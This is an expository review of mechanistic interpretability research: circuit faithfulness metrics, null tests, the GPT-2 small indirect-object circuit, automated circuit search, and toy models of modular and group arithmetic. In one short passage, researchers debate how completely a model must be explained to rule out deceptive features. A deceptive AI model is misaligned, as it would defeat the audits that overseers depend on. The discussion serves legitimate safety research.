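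McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) tried to explain the general job of one attention head in GPT-2 small in *Copy Suppression*, a MATS project that Nanda supervised. Given "All's fair in love and", the model's earlier layers tend to predict "love", because the word has just appeared. The head responds to this prediction by attending to the earlier "love" and lowering its score, which makes "war" more likely. Earlier work had found the same head lowering the score of the correct name in the Mary-and-John task, which was puzzling without knowing the head's general job.

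The team tested the account by removing everything from the head except this mechanism. At each point in a text, the reduced head could respond only to the 5% of earlier words that the model was predicting most strongly, and it could only lower their scores. On a large sample of web text, it kept 76.9% of the original head's effect.

That figure measures how closely the model's predictions matched the original ones. Measured by loss instead, the score was 82% if improvements on some words could offset harm on others, and 45% if they could not. The team also tried a stricter version, in which the head had to decide where to look using only the word the model was predicting. This version kept 25% of the effect, or 61% after they included related words, such as plurals, and fitted two adjustment numbers for every word in the vocabulary.

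### Does an explanation need to recover 99%?

Nanda offered the explanation of this head to Greenblatt and Shlegeris as the best existing account of what a component does across all the text it processes. He put its score at 77%, or 30–40% for the more specific explanation of what determines where the head attends. One of them replied that he would not call 30–40% a complete explanation. They rated induction heads lower still, expecting that a short program that did only strict induction would recover perhaps 10–20% of the loss if it replaced these heads. Nanda answered that he had never claimed the heads did nothing else. He was impressed that similar heads turned up in model after model, which would not happen if networks were simply a mess inside.

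Greenblatt thought that explanations of large models might need to recover about 99% of the model's improvement in loss over a crude baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model predicting from word frequencies alone has a loss of 7.0, GPT-3.5 has 2.1 and GPT-4 has 2.0. An explanation of GPT-4 that recovered 98% of the difference between 7.0 and 2.0 would have a loss of 2.1, no better than GPT-3.5. Greenblatt roughly estimated that an explanation recovering less than 98% loses GPT-4's whole advantage, though he wanted to check the figures. A researcher could therefore explain 90% of a model's performance and still miss all of its dangerous abilities.

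Nanda called this point compelling but did not accept the threshold. He thought that GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 mainly by getting a few crucial things right rather than by being slightly better everywhere, so an explanation with a modest overall score might still capture what mattered. He also blamed the tests for some of the shortfall. An ablation puts a model into a somewhat unnatural state, and the damage counts against the explanation even when the explanation is right. One of the Redwood researchers asked why he didn't simply conclude that the explanation was wrong, and later suggested retraining the rest of the model around the explanation to reduce the problem.

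Nanda also hoped that better tools, such as sparse autoencoders, would clear up much of the mess. The Redwood side thought this argument was coherent, but said it differed from the claim that existing results were promising.

Nanda agreed that the bar had to be very high for one purpose, which was listing every feature in a model to show that none is deceptive. He thought that would need something like 99.9%. The 99% argument is strongest here, because ruling out a hidden behaviour requires covering nearly everything. Finding one may take much less, and the Redwood researchers accepted that strong evidence of deception could be easier to get than strong evidence of its absence.

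Readers of the dialogue also disagreed about the threshold. John Wentworth thought 99% was a sensible everyday rule, but suggested researchers could aim for smaller results, such as showing that a few variables almost fully determine another without yet explaining how. Another commenter objected that existing methods reach 99% only by including a large fraction of the model in the circuit, which defeats the purpose of finding one.

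### Testing against a network that has learned nothing

A score is also hard to judge without knowing what a worthless explanation would get. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number.

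*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. It collects studies in which probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery and causal methods related to subspace patching gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

Its remedy for these cases is a null test. The researcher scores her explanation on the trained network, then applies the whole method again to B copies of the network with random weights. If T is the score on the trained network, the p-value is

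p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least T) / (B + 1).

If three of 100 random copies do as well as the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

The paper applies the test to BERT, a language model from 2018. Probes on every layer told positive from negative film reviews far better than chance, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 randomised copies of the model. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the copies. The other layers also contain this information, but much of it comes from the words themselves and survives random processing. The comparison therefore separates what a network has computed from what was already in its input. Some findings pass the test, including one from another small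 model, where probes read the latitude and longitude of places better from the final layers than from randomised ones.

McDougall and colleagues had already applied the same reduction to the other heads in the last three layers of GPT-2 small. The head they studied scored highest, which supports their account. But many of the others scored over 50%, so the 76.9% is less impressive than it would be if unrelated heads scored near zero.

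*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself treats the random-network comparison as a low bar, because several incompatible explanations may all pass it. For example, parts A and B of a network might each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the network might output 1 if either part is 1. A circuit containing only A reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly, and so does one containing only B, so a researcher who found either one would miss half the mechanism. A preference for smaller circuits would not help her choose between them. Forcing A to 1 when the input is 0 would expose the error in the B-only circuit, which predicts 0 while the network outputs 1. In a large model nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates, so the paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit.

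By then, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) had turned the usual claims about published circuits into statistical hypotheses, with a procedure for testing each, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. Researchers who worked on probes were already making the basic comparison, using random networks, by 2018. Several null tests take no more compute than running the model once, so newcomers could have run them. The 2025 paper exempts exploratory work, which aims to produce hypotheses. Many hackathon and training projects probably belong in that category, though the exemption no longer applies once somebody cites the hypothesis as a finding.

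## Did the circuits found in small language models hold up?

Researchers have re-tested the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 small more than any other circuit in a language model, so it best shows how well such findings hold up. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) called the task indirect object identification: the model must complete a sentence with the recipient's name, Mary, rather than the giver's, John. They tested GPT-2 small on 100,000 sentences generated from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and it gave the correct name a higher probability than the other in 99.3% of cases.

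The team used the logit difference to measure how strongly the model preferred the right name. A logit is the raw score a model gives each possible next word before it converts the scores into probabilities, and the logit difference is the right name's score minus the wrong name's. The full model's logit difference averaged 3.56.

### Three steps and 26 attention heads

The team proposed that the model finds all the names in the sentence, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. They assigned these steps to groups of attention heads. Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John", where they attend to the first and signal that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) carry this signal to the end of the sentence, where it makes the name-mover heads attend less to John. The name-mover heads then attend mostly to Mary and copy her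 name into the prediction. The full circuit has 26 heads, including those in four other groups.

The team found the heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, a narrower kind of activation patching that copies a head's activation from another sentence only along chosen routes, such as the direct route to the output. They then checked separately what each group of heads does. When they passed random names through the copying weights of the name-mover heads, the same name came out among the top five words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

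They set three tests for the circuit as a whole:

- **Faithfulness** compares the circuit running alone with the full model. The team replaced every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names. The logit difference came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit reached 87% of the model's performance.
- **Completeness** checks whether the circuit and the model still match after the same heads are missing from both. They matched when the team removed random heads or whole groups. When the team searched for the most damaging set, the gap grew to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's entire logit difference.
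- **Minimality** checks that every head contributes. For each head, the team looked for a set of other heads whose removal would expose its effect, and each one then changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference.

So the circuit failed the hardest version of the completeness test in the original paper, as Wang and colleagues reported. They also built a simpler circuit that left out the heads that take over when the name-movers fail and the heads that reduce the model's preference for the right name. Its score came within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than that of their main circuit, although it was less complete. A high faithfulness score was therefore weak evidence that they had found every part of the circuit.

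The circuit did yield a prediction that an extra sentence repeating Mary should confuse the model, if the model relies on spotting repeated names. Adding one raised the rate at which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23.4%. With an extra mention of John instead, the error rate was 0.4%. The team conceded that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit. The three-step algorithm also doesn't fully explain the result, because it has no name left to output when both names are repeated, yet the model still chose correctly more than three-quarters of the time.

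Two smaller circuits followed in 2023. Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak traced how a four-layer model without MLP layers predicts the next variable name in a docstring, the description programmers attach to a piece of code.

### Charlie's roller skates

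In February 2023 Casper gave an example that the three-step algorithm gets wrong. In the prompt, Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates, and the prompt ends with "So Bob gave a gift of roller skates to". Bob and Charlie each occur twice, so the algorithm discards both and outputs Alice. Casper checked that GPT-2 small correctly continues with Charlie.

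The example shows that Wang and colleagues explained a narrower ability than the task's name suggests. It doesn't contradict their measurements, which they made on their own templates. A model that can do the task in general must use something besides the proposed algorithm, at least on other sentences, and the circuit doesn't explain what that is.

### How much of the 87% came from the test?

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined how much a faithfulness score depends on how researchers run the ablation. Miller worked at the nonprofit FAR AI and the other two were independent, so the check came from the same community as the work it examined. They listed six choices researchers have to make, including which parts of the model to replace, what to replace them with, and at which words in the sentence. No two of the seven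 earlier studies they compared had made the same choices.

Miller and colleagues then varied the test of the Mary-and-John circuit. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another, but had tested it by replacing whole heads. When Miller and colleagues replaced edges instead, the scores rose substantially. In the version closest to the original hypothesis, the median score was well over 100%, which means that the circuit favored the right name more strongly than the full model did. Replacing activations with values from another sentence, instead of averages, lowered the scores. Replacing activations at every word, instead of only at the words where the circuit was supposed to be inactive, also lowered them.

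The score also depended on the order of averaging. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Averaging first gives 4.5/5, or 90%. Working out each sentence's percentage first gives 75% and 150%, which average 112.5%. Wang and colleagues had averaged first, which gave the lower figure on their data too. Scores also varied widely between sentences, with the middle half spanning up to 50 percentage points, so the circuit matched the model badly on many sentences despite a good average. The choice of method also affected the docstring circuit, whose edge-level score was much better when activations were replaced with averages than with activations from other prompts.

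These results show that the 87% figure depends on both the circuit and the test. They don't show that Wang and colleagues were wrong about what the heads do. Miller and colleagues concluded that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Setting activations to zero destroys the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit has to include the parts that work this out. Replacing them with averages over similar sentences preserves that information, so the circuit only has to choose between the names.

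### Formal tests of four circuits

Later in 2024, *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied three strict tests to published circuits. The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model are equally likely to outperform each other on a random example. The independence test checks whether the model's performance with the circuit removed is unrelated to the full model's performance. The minimality test checks whether every edge in the circuit matters more than edges added at random.

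| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits that researchers programmed into tiny models | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing repeated text, in a small model | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring completion | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Mary-and-John | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The circuits in GPT-2 small did worst. The testers could delete about 20% of the edges in the Mary-and-John circuit and about half of those in the greater-than circuit with little loss of faithfulness. This is compatible with the original minimality result, because Wang and colleagues tested heads instead of edges and could choose which other heads to remove at the same time.

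These standards are severe, and both GPT-2 circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. A circuit can also fail the equivalence test and still give the same answers as the full model, because the test compares how strongly the two prefer those answers. Geng, Zhang and colleagues later found in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) that the published Mary-and-John circuit gave the same answer as the full model on 99% of prompts held back for testing.

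### Automating the search

Finding these circuits by hand took a lot of work. In 2023 Arthur Conmy, who had worked on the Mary-and-John circuit, and four colleagues published a program called ACDC that searches for circuits automatically. It works as follows:

1. The researcher supplies prompts for the task, and a corrupted version of each that lacks the crucial information.
2. ACDC starts with every edge in the model and works backwards from the output.
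3. At each edge, it replaces the activation passing along it with the one from the corrupted prompt.
4. If the model's output changes by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC leaves the edge out for good. Otherwise it puts the edge back.

A higher threshold produces a smaller circuit that matches the model less closely. ACDC addresses part of Casper's complaint about expert labour by automating the search for the important parts. People still have to work out what those parts do, which he considered the harder problem.

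Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC partly on tiny models whose correct circuits they knew, and it did not fully recover them. Miller and colleagues found that the reference circuits listed the edges that matter when activations are set to zero, whereas ACDC replaces them with activations from corrupted prompts. After Miller and colleagues corrected the reference circuits, ACDC and two rival methods recovered them perfectly.

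Faster methods have since overtaken ACDC in general use. Edge attribution patching uses gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes, to estimate the effect of every edge without a separate run of the model for each one. A refined version, EAP-IG, had the best average performance on MIB, the 2025 benchmark for mechanistic methods, according to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026). In that paper's own experiments, on a text-copying task in the four larger of five Pythia models (a family of open language models), ACDC's circuits kept 79–99% of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size kept only 2–15%. But the whole extraction process, which produced 75 circuits, took about 736 hours of GPU time. Which method does better evidently depends on the task and on how small a circuit the researcher wants.

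A better search helps only if better circuits get higher scores. Geng and colleagues checked whether, in pairs of equal-sized circuits, the one with the higher faithfulness score also agreed more often with the full model's answers on new prompts. Among circuits that ACDC and three other methods found for four tasks, the higher-scoring circuit agreed less often in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

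Geng and colleagues got similar reversals without any search method, by swapping some of the edges in published circuits for others. For variants of the Mary-and-John circuit, the score favoured the worse circuit in 6.1% of pairs when they replaced activations with ones from other prompts, and in 24.7% when they used averages. For greater-than, setting activations to zero raised the rate from 4.4% to 53.4%, which is worse than choosing at random. They attribute the reversals to the replaced activations, which give the remaining parts inputs they would not normally receive. In 100 selected cases where the score persistently favoured the worse circuit, restoring some of the original signals reversed 96. Their measure of which circuit is better also involves replacing activations, so it can't reveal the true mechanism either, but it shows that the score often fails to pick the better candidate,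 which is its main purpose.

### More than one circuit for the same behaviour

Another problem is that many different circuits may be equally good. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* by listing every possible circuit in a tiny network. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The researchers found 85 circuits that did the task perfectly on their own. Each had on average about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates, giving more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another.

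The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, which suggests that spare capacity is part of the reason there are so many. Preferring the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation. These were toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accepted that the result might not carry over to language models, but they thought anyone who believed that the problem disappears in larger networks should have to show why.

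Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated circuit searches for three tasks, including Mary-and-John and greater-than, in GPT-2 small and two versions of a Llama model with a billion parameters. They drew 100 resampled datasets for each search, reworded prompts and changed settings. For Mary-and-John in GPT-2 small, they also calculated the exact importance of every edge for each sentence, and found that it varied a great deal between sentences. Fast approximations added more noise, and choosing a circuit from the averaged scores amplified the variation, so small changes in the data or settings produced very different circuits.

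In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts using the same software would write the same thing if a company had to document how its AI system works. Mahale varied seven choices, taking every option from published code, and ran 15,840 combinations on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their edges.

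Mahale then turned each circuit into a standard statement about which layers contribute most and how widely the computation is spread. Pairs of combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement placed the computation mainly in the early layers, and the second most common placed it mainly in the late layers. Much of this disagreement came from differences in circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. Among circuits of equal size, compared only on whether the computation was mainly in early, middle or late layers, the statements differed 27.1% of the time, against 38.2% for random circuits. The search finds something real, but two analysts could still easily contradict each other.

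### Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

The 2026 studies disagree about whether these circuits hold up. Bayat Makou and colleagues say that the circuits often do not. They used ACDC to extract circuits for copying a word from an earlier sequence, drawing the words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, and from a mixed control. The circuits differed between bands and between repeated runs on the same band. In the largest model, only 21–27% of edges recurred in all three runs.

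But a circuit from one run was almost exactly as accurate on the test data for another run in the same band. The edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Activations were also interchangeable between bands. The team concluded that ACDC picks one of many equivalent circuits each time. Their method did detect the difference in a control experiment with small models that used two separate mechanisms.

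They also found that a common way of scoring circuits had hidden this. Keeping every outgoing edge of each chosen component, rather than only the edges ACDC selected, can raise accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Miller and colleagues had found the opposite on the Mary-and-John task, where keeping only the specified edges gave higher scores. Because the two studies used different tasks and measures, we can't assume that either method generally gives higher scores.

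Mahale rejects the idea that the Mary-and-John circuits are interchangeable. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on about 60% of examples, hardly more than chance would produce given their accuracy. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.015. This is good evidence that analysts would report different findings, but not that the model has many mechanisms. A third of the circuits had only ten edges, and the smallest got only about half the examples right, which makes them poor evidence of how the model does the task. The largest circuits were right about 95% of the time, so for them the low score mostly means that their few mistakes fell on different examples.

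The better evidence for different mechanisms comes from changing the sentences. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) first deliberately mixed two tasks, arithmetic and remembering which object is in which box. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the arithmetic circuit scored 0.92 on arithmetic and −0.17 on the boxes, where 1 matches the full model and 0 is no better than a model without the circuit. A circuit from the mixed data scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on the boxes. Nearly all its edges came from the two separate circuits. A researcher who saw only the mixed circuit and its scores could not have told that it contained two mechanisms.

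They then made variants of single tasks, for example with three people instead of two or with letters instead of names, and tested whether the circuits for each pair of variants worked on each other's variant. Both circuits carried over in 43 of 136 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in seven. GPT-2 small was tested on seven pairs of variants of the Mary-and-John sentences, and in none of them did both circuits carry over.

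The one-way failures are hard to interpret because, as Rai and colleagues note, one variant's mechanism may contain the other's. Bayat Makou and colleagues similarly found that circuits for rare words worked better on common words than the reverse, which they attributed to the rare-word circuits being larger. The seven mutual failures are much stronger evidence, and four of them involved Mary-and-John sentences.

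The two teams agree more than their titles suggest. Rai and colleagues also tested a copying task, where all nine pairs carried over in both directions, as Bayat Makou and colleagues would expect. So circuits for simple copying can look different and still do the same job. The Mary-and-John task probably involves several mechanisms that depend on the wording. That also fits the sentence about Charlie's roller skates, though none of these studies tested it.

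### What survived

Findings about the roles of individual heads have held up best, and Bayat Makou and colleagues summarise several studies that support them. Tigges and colleagues followed the Mary-and-John circuit through training and across Pythia models of different sizes, and found that the algorithm stayed stable while particular components changed. Merullo and colleagues found that in GPT-2 medium the circuit shared about 78% of its heads with the circuit for another task, naming the colours of objects. Franco and colleagues found that a name-mover head could carry different signals for different sentence templates while doing the same general job. McDougall and colleagues found that the puzzling heads that push against the right name have a broader function, copy suppression.

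Path patching also lasted. ACDC automates a form of it, and most of the critics used some kind of patching to find the faults described here. Careful researchers now have to state what they replaced, what they replaced it with, and where, because the score means little without those details.

The idea that the task has one complete circuit has held up worst. Wang and colleagues showed in 2022 that their circuit was incomplete, but later researchers kept writing about "the" Mary-and-John circuit. Researchers can now defend a narrower claim, that a particular set of heads and edges is enough to produce the behaviour on the sentences tested, under the ablation used. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running the search several times and keeping the edges that most runs select. A beginner with a small model could do that, although it multiplies the computation needed.

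## Did the findings from toy models hold up?

Circuits in GPT-2 small are hard to judge partly because nobody knows what the right explanation looks like. Toy models avoid much of this problem because their designers know the task exactly and can often run the network on every possible input. Findings by outsiders should therefore have been most likely to hold up in toy models. Three of these findings became well known, and other researchers re-examined each one.

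### Adding by rotation

Neel Nanda was working independently when he reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that adds numbers modulo 113, first in a 2022 post and then in a paper. Modular addition wraps round like a 12-hour clock, where 7 + 8 = 3. Two of Nanda's four co-authors on the paper were also independent, and the other two were at Berkeley.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that a small network had learned to add by rotating around a circle. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon memorised these, but grokking, the late jump to the general rule, came only after about 10,000 passes through the data.

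On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 7 is at 210° and 8 is at 240°. The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, which gives (−0.87, −0.5) for 7 and (−0.5, −0.87) for 8. It then combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = 0.43 − 0.43 = 0

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = 0.25 + 0.75 = 1

A cosine of 0 and a sine of 1 mean 90°, or 3 o'clock. Finally, the network scores each candidate answer by the cosine of the angle between it and 3 o'clock. The answer 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, directly opposite, scores −1.

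The neighbours of the right answer score almost as high as it does, and with 113 numbers they would score more than 0.998, so the network does the same sum on several circles at once. On a second clock where each hour is 150°, 3 again scores 1, but 2 and 4 score −0.87. Adding the scores from the two clocks gives 3 a total of 2 and every other number at most 1. The real network used five circles, each with its own frequency.

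The evidence was unusually good. A formula using only waves at the five predicted frequencies explained 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. When the team replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the loss on unseen sums fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so what the formula left out was mostly noise. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network to guessing, while removing all the others slightly improved it. The team got broadly the same results with other network depths, prime moduli and amounts of training data.

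The algorithm also helped explain grokking. Nanda and his co-authors measured how well the network performed throughout training with only the five frequencies, and how well it performed without them. The rotation mechanism grew steadily while the network was still failing on new sums. Accuracy on those sums jumped only later, when weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, removed the memorised answers.

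### The clock and the pizza

Later in 2023, Zhong, Liu and colleagues at MIT tested whether similar networks learn the same algorithm (*The Clock and the Pizza*, 2023). They called Nanda's algorithm the Clock. It has to multiply one number's cosine by the other's, which a transformer can do with attention. They trained two networks to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with its attention fixed at a constant.

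Both networks placed the numbers on circles, but the one with fixed attention averaged the two points. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 7 and 8 is at 225°, which doubles to 450°, or 90°, the position of 3. The midpoint between 1 and 2 is at 45°, which also doubles to 90°. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to find the line nearest to the midpoint. The regions around these lines look like pizza slices.

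The two algorithms give a candidate answer c different scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w is the angle for one step around the circle. The extra factor in the Pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is zero when the two numbers are opposite each other. On a 12-hour clock, 4 + 10 is 2 and 5 + 11 is 4, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the network can't distinguish their sums on that circle.

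Zhong and colleagues found that the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the fixed-attention network's scores, while the Clock formula explained about 75%. When they reduced this network to a single circle, its overall accuracy dropped to 32.8%, and it failed completely when the two inputs were certain distances apart, as the Pizza account predicts. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, because some circles worked at distances where others failed. The ordinary network reached 100% with three circles, and its accuracy did not depend on the distance between the inputs.

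"The Clock and the Pizza" reports that networks switched sharply between the Clock and Pizza algorithms as attention strength and network width varied. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the Pizza algorithm in parallel, and others used more complicated solutions without circles.

None of this contradicts Nanda's account of his own network, and the ordinary network at MIT behaved much as he had described. But even for a task as simple as addition, researchers can't assume that an explanation of one network applies to a slightly different one.

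Zhong and colleagues had also treated the network's middle layer as a black box. They ran it on every input and established that it doubles the angle, but did not explain how. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) found that the layer's neurons do something close to numerical integration. Each neuron contributes a thin strip of the area under a curve, and the strips add up to roughly the right value.

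Two years after the Pizza paper, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both algorithms are versions of a single strategy. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Similarly, a neuron of a given frequency activates only when the answer belongs to a certain group of numbers, and several frequencies together leave one candidate. A prime such as 113 has no exact groups of this kind, so the network uses approximate ones, made up of numbers close together on the neuron's circle.

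McCracken and colleagues calculated that the number of frequencies needed should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus. The networks they trained, with up to four layers, fitted this prediction well. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) makes the related proposal that clocks and pizzas compute the same geometric map through different intermediate steps.

This account restores some of the generality that the Pizza paper had taken away, but only by describing the networks more coarsely. Multiplying two cosines is still a different operation from averaging two points, and you would still need to know which operation a damaged network used to predict which sums it would get wrong.

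### Did important work build on modular addition?

Nanda himself gave a mixed verdict in his 2024 list, *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers*. He praised the "gorgeous results" but wrote that "nothing important in mech interp has properly built on this". A reader suggested *The Clock and the Pizza* as a counterexample. Nanda thought it was a nice paper but below his bar for important work, which he said fewer than half of the papers on his list would meet.

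Nanda had called the modular addition paper perhaps the only truly rigorous reverse-engineering in the field. Another commenter replied that the Pizza paper was comparably rigorous, as was the integration result, by a trainee Nanda had mentored. Nanda then softened his claim to "one of the most" rigorous. The same commenter said the modular addition paper had drawn him into interpretability, an influence that citations don't measure.

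A lot of later work builds on the paper. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) uses the rotation algorithm as its example of a general solution competing with a memorised one. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in image-generating models that had learned to add.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) extended the algorithm to multiplication, where earlier analyses had found a confusing mixture of all frequencies. Writing every number as a power of the same base turns multiplication into addition of the exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. Once the analysis accounted for this, the frequencies were as tidy as for addition.

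These studies all used small networks doing arithmetic, so Nanda's remark is fairest if "important" means useful for understanding large models. The strongest evidence against it is that language models also represent numbers with waves. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) found that a few frequencies dominated the later layers of two open models, GPT-J and Phi-2, as they added. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) models each number as a point on a helix, with one straight component for its size and circular components that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100.

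The last digit of an ordinary sum is addition modulo 10, so a model that gets the circular part right and the size wrong should miss by a multiple of 10. The 2024 paper found that GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's errors were always multiples of 10, and so were 87% of PaLM-2's. These errors are the only evidence for the closed models, because the researchers could not look inside them. The idea of representing numbers as angles has carried over to large models, but even for the open ones, the paper's evidence is much thinner than it was for the toy network, where a formula accounted for nearly all of the output.

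### Two explanations of the same network

Nanda next tested the idea through MATS, where he supervised a project led by Bilal Chughtai, a participant, on networks that combine permutations, or rearrangements of a set of items. Given two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five items, the network must name the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Mathematicians call such a system of combinable operations a group, and modular addition is another example.

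Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network does this by multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Representation theory, a branch of mathematics, assigns a matrix to every rearrangement so that multiplying two matrices matches doing one rearrangement after the other. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

1. Look up the matrices for the two inputs.
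2. Multiply them.
3. For each candidate answer, multiply the result by the matrix that undoes the candidate, and add up the numbers on the diagonal. The total is largest when the candidate is right, because the two then cancel out.

Rotation around a circle is the special case in which the matrices describe turns, so this would generalise Nanda's result. Chughtai and colleagues found that two sets of matrices explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's output scores. Using only that part of the scores reduced the loss by 70%. When they removed the product of the matrices from the neurons, the loss rose from about two millionths to more than 7. They saw the same patterns in seven groups and two types of network, although the choice of matrices varied between training runs.

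Later that year, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), a team mostly from EleutherAI, re-examined the same kind of network in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and disagreed. They found no sign of matrix multiplication except in the simplest case, where the "matrix" is a single number, 1 or −1. They thought the neurons worked by elimination. A neuron might receive one number from each input, with the two numbers cancelling exactly when the combined rearrangement moves item 1 to place 5. If the neuron becomes active, the answer can't be a rearrangement that makes that move. Neurons for all 25 combinations of item and place are enough to identify the answer. A set of rearrangements that a neuron treats alike in this way is called a coset.

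Stander and colleagues trained 228 networks, and more than 99% of the neurons fitted this pattern to some degree, most of them almost perfectly. The neurons output zero for any negative total, which loses information, because a negative total also means that the numbers did not cancel. If the coset account is right, changing the neurons to keep the size of negative totals should therefore improve the network. When Stander and colleagues made this change, the loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. The matrix account gives no reason to expect this improvement.

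Both explanations had passed peer review and looked credible, partly because of a mathematical coincidence. Any neuron that responds the same way to every member of a coset will also appear to be built from a few particular sets of matrices. Measurements of those matrices therefore seemed to support the matrix explanation whether or not the network multiplied them. Removing either pattern broke the network because both were in the same weights.

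Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that the matrices in these networks move a small set of points onto one another, a structure that both teams had missed. For rearrangements of four items, the points can be the corners of a tetrahedron, and for five items, they can be five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. All the rearrangements that send a point to the same place give a neuron the same input, which is the coset pattern. The matrix pattern appears too because matrices move the points. Three of the four authors were independent, and they did part of the work at MATS.

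This also explains a result from the first paper, where Chughtai and colleagues found that networks learned one set of matrices much more often than another of the same size. The set learned more often needs only five points and 25 neurons, while the other needs ten points and 100 neurons.

### How far did the verification go?

Wu and colleagues tested their account with a compact proof, a program that uses an explanation of a network to guarantee a minimum accuracy without trying every input. The program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and calculates the margin by which the right answer outscores the others. It then calculates the most that the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones. Wherever the margin is bigger than this possible difference, the real network must be right. A wrong or incomplete explanation tends to leave too large a difference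 for the program to guarantee anything.

Wu and colleagues ran this check on 100 networks trained on rearrangements of five items. It took about a third as long as checking every input, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half. Many of these deviated from the explanation in ways the team could identify, such as lacking neurons for some pairs of points. The coset explanation gave no guarantee for any network. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that this is only weak evidence against it, because a partly correct explanation can also fail to give a guarantee.

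Researchers later repeated the coset paper's interventions on a network where they knew the coset explanation could not hold, and the results went in the same direction as before. The original tests could have exposed a wrong explanation, but passing them was weak evidence that the coset explanation was right.

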